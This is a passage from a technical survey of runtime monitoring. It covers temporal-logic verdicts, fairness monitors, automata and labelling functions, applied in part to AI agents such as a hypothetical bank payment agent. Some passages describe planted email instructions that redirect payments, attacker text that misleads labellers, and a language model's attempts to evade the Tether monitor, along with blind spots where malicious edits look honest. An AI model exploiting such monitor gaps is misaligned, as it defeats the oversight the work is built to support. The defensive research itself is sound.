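Here `p` is the identity that tracking software gives to a detected person, and `leaving(p)` is true if that person is near the edge of the picture or about to pass behind something. Without this exception, the monitor would raise an alarm whenever someone walked out of view. The tracking software can also cause false alarms by giving the same person a new identity in the next frame.

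The monitor receives the detector's output but not the *ground truth*, which is what is actually on the street. The table shows the consequences.

| On the street | Detected in frames 1 to 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| a pedestrian | yes, yes, no, yes | violation |
| nobody | yes, yes, no, no | violation |
| a pedestrian | no, no, no, no | no violation |
| a poster of a person | yes, yes, yes, yes | no violation |

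The first two cases break the rule between frames 2 and 3. In one, the detector stops reporting a real person, and in the other, it stops reporting a person who was never there. The monitor detects that there is an error but can't identify which frame is wrong. In the third case, which is the most dangerous of the four, and in the fourth, the detector is wrong in every frame, but the monitor raises no alarm because the errors are consistent.

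A second source of information helps to catch wrong sensor readings. The GPS module of one aircraft reported speeds that were off by up to 1.5 m/s while people pushed it across an enclosed yard by hand, mainly because the walls reflected the satellite signals. For superARTIS, Baumeister and colleagues therefore compare the GPS position with one calculated from the accelerometer. A trigger fires if the two differ by more than half a metre, which means that at least one of them is wrong. Agreement makes both more credible, as long as they don't tend to fail together.

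This check also has errors. The monitor calculates position by adding up acceleration into speed and speed into distance, so a small constant error in the accelerometer causes a position error that grows with the square of the time. An error of 0.01 m/s² puts the position off by half a metre after ten seconds, which would set off the alarm even if the GPS module were perfect. A rule for long flights would need to correct the calculated position regularly or compare the sensors only over short periods.

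### Comparing one run with another

A rule can also require consistency across runs, for example that a fact-checker give a claim the same label however it is worded. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) observe in *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, that automated fact-checkers generally don't record whether a reworded claim would have received the same label. One run contains only one claim and one label, so finding a violation requires comparing at least two runs. A system breaks the rule if it labels "The city closed the bridge in May" true in one run and "In May, the city shut the bridge" false in another.

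Such a rule is a *hyperproperty*. An ordinary specification, as a set of allowed traces, lets a monitor judge every run separately. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces. A system obeys it if the whole set of traces it can produce is one of the allowed sets. In a formula, variables such as π and π′ stand for entire runs:

`∀π ∀π′ (same_claim(π, π′) → label(π) = label(π′))`

The bank could use the same pattern against planted instructions. If two inboxes differ only in an email from a stranger, the agent should pay the same account in both runs:

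`∀π ∀π′ (same_except_stranger(π, π′) → payee(π) = payee(π′))`

To check these rules, a monitor has to store earlier runs and compare each new one with them. One mismatched pair is enough to establish a violation, but it does not show which run was wrong. The main difficulty is finding pairs, because two of the bank's real inboxes will almost never differ by only one email. The bank can create a pair by running the agent again on an edited copy of an inbox, with payments switched off, though this is closer to testing than to passive monitoring. Violations of some hyperproperties cannot be detected even this way. For example, a privacy rule might require every run to have a counterpart with the same visible log but a different customer. No finite set of runs can establish a violation of that rule, because a missing counterpart might still appear in a later run.

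Language models add another problem because they can give different answers to the same words. If a fact-checker labels a claim true 90% of the time and false 10%, two runs on the same wording will disagree 18% of the time. A single mismatch between two wordings is therefore weak evidence that the wording changed the label. Running each wording many times and comparing how often each label occurs would be more informative.

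### Rates and groups

A limit on an error rate also concerns many runs. Suppose an agent may make a mistake in at most 1% of payments. One wrong payment does not break this rule. Even two mistakes in the first hundred payments are weak evidence of a violation, because an agent with a true rate of exactly 1% will make two or more in about 26% of batches of 100. To count mistakes, the bank has to find out which payments were wrong, perhaps from customers' complaints.

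The observed rate of mistakes describes only the cases in the log. *Algorithmic Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2025) shows that a monitor can track this rate exactly by storing one value and updating it after each case. The underlying rate is the probability of a mistake in the next case, which the monitor can only estimate. Without any assumptions, even an enormous log would not determine the long-run rate, because the agent could start behaving differently after the last recorded payment.

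Fairness rules compare such rates between groups. *Demographic parity* limits the difference between the probabilities of a favourable decision A:

|P(A = 1 | G = 1) − P(A = 1 | G = 0)| ≤ ε

G is the group a person belongs to, and ε is the tolerance. Suppose a bank accepts 62% of loan applications from one group and 55% from the other, and the tolerance is 3 points. The observed gap is 7 points, but part of it may be due to chance.

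Hoeffding's inequality limits how far chance can push an observed rate from the underlying one. It assumes n independent cases with the same underlying rate. The observed rate then lies within

e = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of the underlying rate with probability at least 1 − δ. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, combine intervals of this kind by adding up their error probabilities. For 95% confidence in the gap, the bank can allow each group an error probability of 2.5%, so δ = 0.025. The possible errors of the two rates then add up.

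- With 1,000 cases per group, e is 4.7 points. The gap is 7 ± 9.4 points, which gives an interval from −2.4 to 16.4. It includes zero, so the bank may be treating both groups alike.
- With 10,000 cases per group, e is 1.5 points. The gap is 7 ± 3.0 points, so it lies between about 4 and 10. The whole interval is above the tolerance, and the monitor can report a violation.

Between these two results, the verdict is "not yet decided". Applying the inequality directly to the difference gives a tighter interval of 7 ± 6.1 points for 1,000 cases. This interval excludes zero but includes gaps below 3 points, so the verdict on the rule does not change. With separate intervals, the monitor needs more than 9,700 cases per group to report that a bank is within the tolerance, even if the observed gap is zero.

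The 7-point gap can arise even if the bank treats similar applicants the same. Suppose it accepts 80% of applications for small loans and 30% of those for large ones, in both groups. If 64% of the first group and 50% of the second ask for small loans, the overall acceptance rates are 62% and 55%. Demographic parity fails, but *conditional statistical parity*, which compares people who apply for the same kind of loan, holds. The people who write the rule have to decide whether loan size is a legitimate reason for the difference.

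### Checking after every decision

The 95% in the calculation applies to one check, made at a time chosen in advance. A runtime monitor updates its result after every case, which gives it many more chances to be wrong. If twenty independent intervals each have 95% confidence, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them misses the true value. Successive checks of a growing log share most of their data, so they are not independent and the risk grows more slowly. Even so, Cano and colleagues point out that a monitor with bounds of this kind will almost surely be wrong at least once in an endless run. It would eventually report a false violation for a bank whose true gap was exactly 3 points.

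The remedy is a wider interval that holds at all times together. For this, Cano and colleagues use

e = √(1.1 · (2 ln(π ln(t) / √6) + ln(2/δ)) / t)

where t is the number of cases so far and π is the ordinary 3.14. With probability at least 1 − δ, the underlying rate stays inside the interval at every moment of the run, so the bank may look whenever it likes and stop whenever it likes. The next table shows the cost, if the observed rates remain at 62% and 55%.

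| Cases per group | Gap, one planned check | Gap, valid at every moment |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −2.4 to 16.4 points | −12.6 to 26.6 points |
| 10,000 | 4.0 to 10.0 points | 0.6 to 13.4 points |
| 30,000 | 5.3 to 8.7 points | 3.3 to 10.7 points |

At 10,000 cases the continuous monitor can't yet report a violation. It needs about 26,000 cases per group, compared with about 5,500 for a single planned check. A small lender might take years to collect that many. It could instead check once a quarter and divide the permitted error among those checks.

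Both formulas also require each rate to stay constant and cases to be independent. Cano and colleagues illustrate the danger with two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Someone tosses one coin for a long while before switching to the other. Heads and tails are equally common in the long run, but a monitor designed for a single coin would report a bias with high confidence. A lender that alternates between generous and strict periods could cause the same error.

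Henzinger and colleagues therefore also study systems that move at random between hidden states. Their monitor needs an upper limit on the mixing time τ, which is roughly how long the starting state keeps affecting the system. For a simple rate, the interval is 3√τ times as wide as Hoeffding's, so the monitor needs 9τ times as many cases to reach the same precision, or ninety times as many if the mixing time is ten steps. For a commercial system whose workings are secret, it's unclear where the limit on τ would come from. In their experiments on lending and college admissions, the monitors took less than a millisecond per update, so computing time is not the obstacle.

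### Fairness monitors on recorded decisions

Some monitors lack these guarantees but raise alarms earlier. In *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025) use RTLola to group the events in one long log by person and treat each person as a separate case. The monitor starts with κ imaginary cases, a fraction γ of which have the outcome in question, so that the first few real cases don't cause alarms. If s of n real cases had the outcome, the monitor estimates its rate as (s + γκ) / (n + κ). With γ = 0.5 and κ = 24, rejecting the first applicant lowers the estimated acceptance rate from 50% to 48% rather than to zero.

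They tried these settings on simulated hiring with a tolerance of 10 points. One simulated company accepted half of all applicants, and the other accepted 50% of men but only 20% of women. The monitor raised no alarm for the first company. For the second, it raised alarms continuously from about the 85th time step. A single planned check using Hoeffding intervals would need about 220 applicants per group to establish the same violation. The monitor's alarm is faster but has no known probability of error, so its reliability depends on the settings. They also simulated university seminars, comparing random selection of students with a method that evens out acceptance rates between the sexes. At a tolerance of 10 points, random selection caused about 6 times as many alarms as the balancing method when κ was 30, and 187 times as many when κ was 80. They recommend choosing the settings by simulation,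 which requires a reasonable estimate of the number of applicants.

The same study replayed real assessments by COMPAS, a program that estimates for US courts how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The assessments were made in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The rule was *equalised odds*, which compares the groups' error rates. Among people who did not reoffend, a similar share of each group should have received a high-risk score, and likewise among those who did. The monitor used a tolerance of 10 points and 100 imaginary cases. It could not count anyone as a non-reoffender until two years after the screening, because COMPAS predicts reoffending over a two-year period. After the first outcomes became available, the monitor took less than a month to detect a violation between African-American and European-American defendants, whose false positive rates quickly diverged.

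Baumeister and colleagues consider the two-year wait minor for a tool that courts use for a long time, but courts would have kept using the scores during the wait. A faster monitor could not have helped, because the missing information was what the defendants would do. Demographic parity doesn't depend on outcomes, so a monitor could check it from the first day, but it is a different measure of fairness.

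*FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) adds probability operators to RTLola, which shorten the COMPAS rule for true positives from 30 lines to 13. The paper also gives a one-line example for equalised odds, but it covers only people who did not reoffend, and equalised odds also requires checking those who did.

They applied the tool to a public EU database in which large platforms must give reasons for their moderation decisions. For the Google Play Store in December 2025, they compared the daily share of decisions made by software alone across content languages. The share was consistently above 90% for Italian and English. For German it varied widely, often falling below 80% and approaching 100% at weekends. They suggest that a shortage of moderators who speak certain languages may explain such differences. The weekend pattern fits a staffing explanation, but the plotted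 rates have no confidence intervals, so a drop in the German share on any single day could also be due to a small number of cases.

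## How a monitor reaches a verdict

LTL is defined over infinite traces, but a monitor has only the events recorded so far. For example, after the bank agent has read its inbox, the log doesn't determine whether the agent will eventually make a payment. The monitor therefore needs a definition of when a finite log is enough for a verdict, and an algorithm that computes the verdict after each event.

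### Verdicts on an unfinished trace

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, proposed a definition with three values. For a finite log u and a formula φ, the verdict is

- satisfied, if every infinite trace that begins with u satisfies φ;
- violated, if every infinite trace that begins with u violates φ;
- not yet decided, if some of these traces satisfy φ and others violate it.

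For the bank's approval rule, the verdict after `read_inbox` and `get_transactions` is "not yet decided". In some continuations the customer approves the payment before the agent makes it, and in others the agent pays without approval. If the next event is an unapproved `send_money`, every continuation violates the rule.

The definition includes continuations that the agent would never produce. This suits a black-box system, since the monitor cannot rule any of them out. It also makes "satisfied" and "violated" final, because the monitor gives either verdict only when it holds for every possible continuation.

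A monitor can't calculate the verdict on a formula by combining the verdicts on its parts. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) shows this with two formulas. Before the first event, both halves of `F a ∨ F ¬a` are undecided, but the whole formula is already satisfied because `a` must be either true or false at that event. Both halves of `F b ∨ F ¬c` are also undecided, and so is the whole formula.

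Amjad and colleagues therefore replace the verdict on each part with two sets of traces, those that establish the part and those that refute it. They show how to build the sets for a whole formula from the sets for its parts. These sets are usually infinite, so a working monitor needs a more compact record of what it has determined from the log, such as another formula.

### Rewriting the rule after each event

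In *progression*, the monitor rewrites the rule after each event into a formula that the rest of the trace must satisfy. Alamdari and colleagues use this method to monitor AI agents. Let prg(φ) be the result of rewriting φ after the current event:

- a proposition p becomes True if p is true at this event, and False otherwise;
- prg(¬φ) = ¬prg(φ), prg(φ ∧ ψ) = prg(φ) ∧ prg(ψ), and likewise for ∨;
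- prg(X φ) = φ;
- prg(G φ) = prg(φ) ∧ G φ;
- prg(F φ) = prg(φ) ∨ F φ;
- prg(φ U ψ) = prg(ψ) ∨ (prg(φ) ∧ (φ U ψ)).

The last line means that either ψ holds now, or φ holds now and the same "until" condition applies from the next event on. The monitor then simplifies the result, for instance by shortening True ∧ φ to φ. The verdict is "satisfied" if only True is left and "violated" if only False is left. For any other formula, the monitor reports "not yet decided" and waits for the next event.

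These rules look forwards, so the approval rule has to be in its forward-looking form, `(¬send U approved) ∨ G ¬send`. The table shows what happens to each half on the log without an approval.

| Event | `¬send U approved` | `G ¬send` | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_inbox` | False ∨ (True ∧ (¬send U approved)), so unchanged | True ∧ G ¬send, so unchanged | not yet decided |
| `get_transactions` | unchanged | unchanged | not yet decided |
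| `send_money` | False ∨ (False ∧ …), so False | False ∧ …, so False | violated |

If the third event is `approve_payment` instead, the left half becomes True ∨ …, which is True, and the verdict is "satisfied".

The monitor rewrites the formula at each step so that the trace satisfies the old formula from that step on exactly when it satisfies the new one from the next step on. The monitor can therefore discard each event after processing it. Alamdari and colleagues prove that their monitor's definite verdicts are correct if the propositions for each event are correct.

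However, a definite verdict may come late, because the monitor must first detect that the formula is equivalent to True or False. Amjad and colleagues give the example `X a ∨ X ¬a`, which every trace satisfies. Basic simplifiers don't detect this until one more event has turned the formula into `a ∨ ¬a`. In other cases the monitor may never detect the equivalence. It could detect every case by translating the formula and its negation into automata and checking whether each accepts any trace, but this is slow. Amjad and colleagues prove that progression with a perfect simplifier gives exactly the three-valued verdicts. Alamdari and colleagues accept an imperfect simplifier, citing earlier researchers who found that the cases it misses seldom occur in real specifications.

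Simplification also keeps formulas from growing indefinitely. Under the rule `G(invoice → F paid)`, each new invoice adds another copy of `F paid`, and the monitor has to remove the duplicates. EAGLE, the framework by Barringer and colleagues, does this by converting every formula into a standard form. For a rule of size n, its memory use is at most proportional to n·2ⁿ, and its time per event to n²·2²ⁿ. For n = 10, these expressions come to about 10,000 and 105 million. These limits don't depend on the length of the log. Many rules stay far below them, and the approval rule never exceeds its original length.

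Barringer and colleagues used EAGLE to test a planetary rover's control program, which has 35,000 lines of C++. Another program generated plans for the rover and formulas that each execution should satisfy. The first run revealed a previously unknown error, in which one task failed to recognise that another had ended too early.

### Compiling the rule in advance

Engineers can also compile the rule into an automaton before the run, so that the monitor doesn't have to rewrite formulas during it. The automaton for the approval rule has three states.

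| Current state | After an approval | After a transfer | After any other event |
|---|---|---|---|
| not yet decided | satisfied | violated | not yet decided |
| satisfied | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| violated | violated | violated | violated |

During the run, the monitor only has to look up the next state. The three states correspond to the three formulas that progression can produce for this rule: the rule itself, True and False. Progression in effect builds the states during the run, and builds only those that the log reaches.

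For an arbitrary LTL formula φ, the construction starts with Büchi automata, which are finite machines that read infinite traces. It has four steps:

1. Build one Büchi automaton that accepts the traces satisfying φ and another that accepts those satisfying ¬φ.
2. In each automaton, mark the states from which it can still accept some infinite trace.
3. Assign a verdict to every finite log. If the log leaves the automaton for φ in no marked state, φ is violated. If it leaves the automaton for ¬φ in no marked state, φ is satisfied. Otherwise the verdict is "not yet decided".
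4. Combine both automata into one deterministic machine, which has exactly one next state for each event, and merge states that always lead to the same verdicts.

According to *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025), in the worst case the Büchi automaton is exponentially larger than the formula, and the finished monitor is doubly exponentially larger. Ignoring constants, a formula of size 5 could need 2⁵ = 32 states in the Büchi automaton and 2³², or about 4.3 billion, in the monitor. Bauer and colleagues' method already produces the smallest deterministic monitor for each formula, so a better compiler would not make the monitors for the worst formulas any smaller.

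The difficulty comes partly from requiring an exact verdict as early as possible. According to *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (2018), computing the exact three-valued verdict is PSPACE-complete. The paper also describes a weaker definition that a monitor can evaluate in polynomial time by combining the verdicts on a formula's parts. However, a monitor using this definition can't recognise formulas that are always true or always false, such as `F a ∨ F ¬a`, which is always true.

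Alamdari and colleagues prefer progression for AI agents because it keeps the rules separate and readable. The monitor can identify the broken rule, and the monitor's owner can add or remove rules without recompiling an automaton. A separate automaton for each rule can also identify the broken one. Two hundred rules like the approval rule need only three states each this way, while one combined automaton could need up to 3²⁰⁰ states. Progression is more useful if the rules change often or if someone wants to read what the agent still has to do. Automata are faster for a few fixed rules on a busy system.

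### What the monitor has to remember

Rules about the past need a different treatment, because the monitor has already discarded the earlier events. Barringer and colleagues solve this by storing the previous value of each past-time condition. For `O approved`, that value is a single bit:

new value = approved ∨ old value

The bit starts as false. For `¬revoked S approved`, the new value is approved ∨ (¬revoked ∧ old value). An approval sets the bit to true, and a later revocation sets it back to false.

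The two forms of the approval rule allow the same traces, but a simple monitor can give them different verdicts. After an approval, the forward-looking form becomes True, so the verdict is "satisfied". The other form, `G(send_money → O approved)`, remains in place with the bit for `O approved` set to true. Unless the simplifier is built to use the fact that this bit can never become false again, the monitor keeps reporting "not yet decided". This doesn't matter if the bank only wants to detect violations.

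To check a rule that refers to data values, a monitor must store more than a bit. EAGLE can store a value inside the remaining requirement. In an example by Barringer and colleagues, whenever a variable x has a positive value k, another variable y must eventually have the same value. Each time x is positive, the monitor adds a requirement containing the current k. The bank could treat numbered invoices the same way, with the rule `G ∀n (invoice(n) → F paid(n))`. After invoices 17 and 18, the monitor stores `F paid(17) ∧ F paid(18)` along with the rule. A payment for invoice 17 removes only the requirement for that invoice.

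To check conditions about the past, a first-order monitor such as MonPoly stores a table of values instead of a single bit. How fast these tables grow depends on the rule.

| Rule | What the monitor stores | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| A transfer needs an earlier approval | one bit | none |
| A transfer needs an approval that nobody has revoked since | one bit | none |
| A transfer needs an approval from the last 24 hours for the same payee and amount | the approvals of the last 24 hours | depends on how many approvals arrive per day |
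| A transfer may go only to a known payee | every known account number | continues as new accounts appear |
| A transfer needs its own unused approval | every approval's identifier and whether a transfer has used it | continues as approvals arrive |

A time limit lets the monitor delete old entries. Without one, the tables can grow for as long as the agent runs, whatever the size of the formula.

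### A rule that stays undecided

The invoice rule has a more basic problem, even without invoice numbers. Let R stand for `G(invoice → F paid)`. When an invoice arrives, the part inside the brackets becomes False ∨ F paid, so the rewritten formula is F paid ∧ R. A payment turns F paid into True, which leaves R. The next table covers all the cases.

| Event | If the formula was R | If the formula was F paid ∧ R |
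|---|---|---|
| invoice | F paid ∧ R | F paid ∧ R |
| payment | R | R |
| anything else | R | F paid ∧ R |

The monitor alternates between these two formulas forever. A better simplifier wouldn't produce a verdict, because neither formula is equivalent to True or False. From any point in the log, the agent can still satisfy the rule by paying everything it owes, or violate it by never paying again after another invoice arrives. The verdict is therefore "not yet decided" for every finite log, even one in which the agent has ignored an invoice for ten years.

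In a *safety property*, every violation can be detected after finitely many steps. The approval rule is a safety property because a single unapproved transfer violates it, whatever happens later. In a *liveness property*, any finite trace can still continue in a way that satisfies the property. The invoice rule and `F approved` are both liveness properties.

Amjad and colleagues give a new proof of Alpern and Schneider's classic theorem that every property is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property. In the shop rule `¬ship U paid`, the safety part forbids shipping before payment, and the liveness part requires eventual payment. A monitor can report that the shop shipped too early, but not that the customer will never pay.

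A monitor can reach a verdict on some liveness properties. `F approved` is satisfied at the first approval, even though no finite log can violate it. Pnueli and Zaks (2006) therefore call a property monitorable after a log u if some finite continuation of u leads to a definite verdict. Bauer and colleagues require this for every log u, and this stricter sense is the usual meaning of *monitorable*. All safety properties are monitorable, as is every property whose satisfaction always shows after finitely many steps. The invoice rule is not monitorable after any log.

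A weaker definition, which Amjad and colleagues also describe, requires only that at least one finite log leads to a definite verdict. The bank would meet it by joining its approval rule and its invoice rule with ∧:

`G(send_money → O approved) ∧ G(invoice → F paid)`

Until the customer approves something, a transfer produces the verdict "violated". Once the customer has approved something, no transfer can violate the approval rule, and only the invoice rule remains. The monitor can then never reach a verdict on the combined rule. Monitoring the two rules separately makes this visible, because the approval rule gets its own verdict of "satisfied".

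Non-monitorable rules are not rare in the literature. *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Finite- and Infinite-State Systems* (Tian, 2022) cites an experiment in which 44% of the formulas were non-monitorable. That experiment did not involve AI agents, so the share among a bank's rules could be quite different.

### Deadlines, session ends and assumptions

The simplest fix is to add a deadline. `G(invoice → F[0,30] paid)` requires a payment within 30 days of each invoice, which turns the rule into a safety property. The three-valued definition also works for rules with time limits, as Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart showed in *Monitoring of real-time properties*.

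In EAGLE, the monitor adds the time limit to the current clock time and stores the result. With a 30-day limit, an invoice on day 4 creates the requirement "paid by day 34". If the next event has a timestamp of day 35, the requirement becomes False, even if that event is the payment. The monitor also needs regular clock signals to detect that an agent has stopped acting.

Adding a deadline changes the rule, since the original permits a payment on day 31. Someone has to choose the limit, although invoices usually state a due date that the bank can use. Even if the agent always pays on time, the monitor never reaches the verdict "satisfied", because another invoice may still arrive. It can only report that there has been no violation so far.

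A bank that doesn't want a deadline can judge the log at the end of a session. Finite-trace semantics treats the log as the whole trace, so when the log ends, EAGLE counts every remaining "always" requirement as true and every remaining "eventually" requirement as false. R on its own becomes true, while F paid ∧ R becomes false. A session with an unpaid invoice therefore fails, even if the agent planned to pay the next morning. The verdict also comes too late to affect the session.

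Some monitors apply finite-trace semantics after every event, as though the session had just ended. Amjad and colleagues describe such a logic, RV-LTL, which replaces "not yet decided" with "presumably true" or "presumably false". These provisional verdicts can change with every event. In their example, a light is required to be on infinitely often. A light that keeps flashing on and off meets this requirement, but the verdict at any moment depends only on whether the light is on. If the bank agent received an invoice every morning and paid it every evening, the verdict would be "presumably false" at noon and "presumably true" at midnight. These verdicts can help staff find unpaid invoices, but they don't measure whether the agent is reliable.

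Tian instead adds assumptions about the system, so the monitor considers only continuations that the assumptions allow. Suppose the bank's software permits no payments or new invoices after an account closes. The monitor can then reach the following verdicts.

| Log | Verdict |
|---|---|
| invoice, account closed | violated, because no payment can follow |
| invoice, payment, account closed | satisfied, because no further invoice can arrive |
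| account closed, payment | outside the assumptions |

The last row uses a fourth verdict, which indicates that the assumptions were wrong. Assumptions can also let a monitor reach a verdict earlier. For example, one of the two conflicting refund rules requires a confirmation right after a refund, and the other requires a log entry right after it. If the agent can make only one call at a time, it can't satisfy both, so a monitor that checks the rules together can report a violation as soon as the agent makes a refund.

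Tian shows that monitoring under assumptions is in general as complex as model checking, so a monitor this precise may no longer be lightweight. The verdict is also only as reliable as the assumptions. Tian notes that for any rule, some assumption makes a verdict possible, but it may be a useless one. If the bank assumes that its agent eventually pays every invoice, the verdict is "satisfied" before the first event, and the monitor checks nothing. An assumption about the bank's account software is much easier to justify than one about a language model.

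A deadline is the best repair for an agent that runs indefinitely. Such an agent has no final session at which the monitor could judge it, and provisional verdicts would keep changing. Assumptions help only if the surrounding software guarantees something relevant, as with closed accounts. If each numbered invoice has a deadline, the monitor reports every late payment as soon as it is late, and it can delete an invoice from memory once the agent has paid it or the deadline has passed.

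### Monitoring after a violation

Final verdicts are a problem in long runs. One late payment permanently violates the deadline rule, so the monitor would have nothing new to report about the next thousand invoices. Alamdari and colleagues therefore offer a version of their monitor that restores the original rule after each definite verdict and continues with the next event.

Restoring the rule also erases the monitor's record of earlier events. On the bank's log with an approval, `approve_payment` satisfies the forward-looking approval rule. The monitor then restores the rule, which contains no trace of the approval, and reports the next event, `send_money`, as a violation. This is a false alarm, because the payment was approved. Ferrando likewise warns that a reset can remove an approval or a revocation that later decisions depend on.

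The monitors that Tian describes can restart the evaluation while keeping their record of earlier events. With `G(send_money → O approved)`, the monitor can restart at any transfer, and an approval from before the restart still makes `O approved` true. The bank could also keep the bit for `O approved` and report a separate result for each transfer, much as MonPoly reports every moment a condition fails.

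### Verified monitors

The approval rule's automaton is small enough to check by hand. A monitor that handles time limits, data and nested operators is more complicated, and a bug could make it miss violations. Some researchers therefore prove their monitors correct with a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof.

Amjad and colleagues wrote all their definitions and proofs in more than 2,900 lines of Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant. Their result about progression covers the rewriting rules but no particular simplifier, so a developer who implements the rules with a faulty simplifier could still get wrong verdicts without any error in the proof.

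VeriMon's developers wrote a monitor for MFOTL in Isabelle/HOL, proved that its output agrees with the definition of the logic, and generated executable code from the verified version. The proof applies to every formula the monitor supports and to every log, including untested logs. A verified monitor can also be used to check a faster, unverified monitor. If the two disagree about a log, at least one of them contains an error, most likely the unverified one.

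Tian's tool, NuRV, can produce a monitor as a model that a model checker can read. An engineer can then verify the monitor for one specific rule without proving anything about the program that generated it.

All these proofs take a formula and a sequence of events as given. They don't cover the code that reads the log file or the compiler that turns the monitor into machine instructions. They also don't establish that the formula expresses the bank's policy, so a verified monitor would still apply the mistaken endpoint in the formula for the 24-hour consent rule. And they can't show that anyone gave an approval recorded in the log.

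## Turning logs and text into events

A monitor needs the truth value of propositions such as `approved` at each step, but an AI agent's log consists of messages, tool calls and results. In conventional software, an engineer can tie `approved` to a particular button or method call. A customer chatting with the bank's agent might approve a payment just by writing "Fine by me", so a program or person has to decide whether that sentence makes `approved` true. If the decision is wrong, the monitor will be applying the rule to an incorrect record, even if it applies the rule correctly.

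### Labelling functions

Alamdari and colleagues call the missing component a *labelling function*. It takes the history of inputs i and outputs o up to step t and returns the propositions that are true at that step:

L(i₁, o₁, …, iₜ, oₜ) ⊆ P

Here P is the set of all propositions in the rules. The function takes the whole history because one message is often not enough to tell which propositions are true. For example, "Yes, go ahead" approves a payment only if the agent has just asked about one.

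Under this definition, the function can be a fixed rule, a trained classifier, a person or a language model. For example, after the agent asks "Shall I pay Acme's invoice for €40?", a fixed rule could make `approved` true if the customer's reply contains "yes" or "approve".

| Reply | Fixed rule | Careful reader |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, go ahead." | approved | approved |
| "Fine by me." | not approved | approved |
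| "Who has to approve this?" | approved | not approved |
| "Yes, I saw it. Is it correct?" | approved | not approved |
| "Yes, but only €30." | approved | approved for a different amount |

A language model would probably get most of these right. But it may label the same reply differently on another day, and an attacker can write text to mislead it. No labeller can give a good answer for the last row unless `approved` has an argument for the amount.

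Fixed rules work well on data with a fixed format. ContrAgent, the system by Xiao and colleagues, uses only fixed rules, so the same log always produces the same labels. Its tests check, for example, whether the agent called a certain tool, whether an argument matches a pattern, and whether the caller holds a permission. ContrAgent can also search the model's text for a pattern, but this has the same weakness as the rule in the table. Tests on a tool's result can run only after the tool returns, which is too late for a decision about that call.

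Other researchers apply temporal rules directly to conversations. *CaMeLoT* (2026) mentions TemporalGuard, which uses past-time temporal logic to check the conversation so far. Its rules also depend on what counts as an event in a chat.

### Where to observe the agent

An agent leaves records at several levels, including the model's text, its tool calls, and system calls. *System calls* are the requests a running program makes to the operating system to do things like open a file or send data. For example, if an agent runs a script that uploads a report, the script makes system calls to send the data.

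| Observation point | Record | What the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model's text | "I've uploaded the status report." | whether the agent uploaded anything |
| Tool call | `run("python report.py")` | what the script does |
| System calls | the script opens `servers.csv`, connects to a server and sends data | what the data mean and whether anyone wanted them sent |

For the bank agent, the tool call is usually the best place to look, because a `send_money` call includes the payee and the amount. An agent that can run arbitrary commands is harder to observe this way. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for such agents that works on system calls. In the paper's main example, an agent may upload a status report to an outside server but must not send out the company's inventory.

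| Step | Command | Contents of the report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | upload `report.txt` | public | allowed |
| 2 | copy `servers.csv`, the inventory, to `report.txt` | sensitive from now on | allowed |
| 3 | upload `report.txt` | sensitive | violation |

The commands in steps 1 and 3 are identical, so a check on the single command can't tell them apart. A monitor that looks for copy commands in the agent's tool calls would also miss a file copied inside a Python script. Tether runs each command in an isolated environment first and derives the events from the resulting system calls. When a process writes to a file, Tether records a copy if the process has already read one other file, or a combination if it has read several. Tether also treats any output the agent can read as a read of the files it came from, because their contents may now be in the model's context.

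System calls show which files a process opened, but not how it used them. If a script reads `a.txt` and then writes something unrelated to `b.txt`, Tether still treats `b.txt` as a copy of `a.txt`. This avoids missed leaks but causes false alarms. For example, the search command `grep -r` opens every file in a directory, including secret ones, so Tether treats the agent as having read the secrets and blocks further actions. Reads of secret or sensitive files like these account for 17 of the 74 harmless runs that Tether flagged in tests. In another 50, the agent edited a protected file although its task didn't call for this, and in 7 it contacted an undeclared server. Sistla and colleagues consider those 57 alarms justified.

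Tether's conversion of system calls into events is a labelling function too, and its designers could test it against known answers. They generated random chains of file operations, so they knew where the data went. They then carried out each chain with randomly chosen commands and compared Tether's events with the true ones. In a separate test, they asked a language model to get past the monitor in ten small tasks. The attacks succeeded 40% of the time against an early version and never against the third. One bug they fixed involved hard links, which give a file a second name. A bank could not test a labeller for customers' messages in quite this way, because no program can generate every way of saying yes along with the correct label.

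Moving to a lower level also loses information. If an agent adds a malicious line to a program it is allowed to edit, the system calls look like those of an honest edit. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of the runs in the MonitoringBenchHonest collection and 22.1% of those in LinuxArena require inspecting content for this reason. They suggest adding a language model to classify such actions, but the guarantee would then depend on the classifier.

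One rule can need several observation points. In `G(send_money → O approved)`, the `send_money` event comes from a tool call, while the `approved` event comes from a customer's message or the bank's confirmation page. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the value of formal monitoring depends as much on what the log contains as on the range of rules the language can express.

### Different histories that look the same

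Ferrando gives an exact condition for whether a monitor receives enough information. Let H be the set of histories that can occur, obs(τ) the part of history τ that reaches the monitor after filtering and labelling, and b(τ) the correct verdict. The view is sufficient if, for all histories τ and τ′ in H,

obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies b(τ) = b(τ′).

If this condition fails, at least two histories produce the same view but need different verdicts. A monitor that uses only the view must give both the same verdict, so it is wrong about at least one. If the condition holds, all histories with the same view share one correct verdict, and an exact monitor can report it. The condition guarantees that such a monitor exists but doesn't provide an algorithm for it.

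Suppose the bank agent is working on two invoices, as tasks 17 and 18, and the logging software drops the task number.

| | History A | History B | View in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | customer approves task 17 | customer approves task 18 | `approved` |
| Step 2 | agent pays for task 17 | agent pays for task 17 | `send_money` |
| Correct verdict | allowed | violation | |

A better formula or a faster algorithm can't help, because the task number is lost before the monitor starts. The monitor could stop the payment in history B by rejecting every ambiguous payment, but it would then also reject the one in history A and every other payment with an earlier approval, since all approvals look alike.

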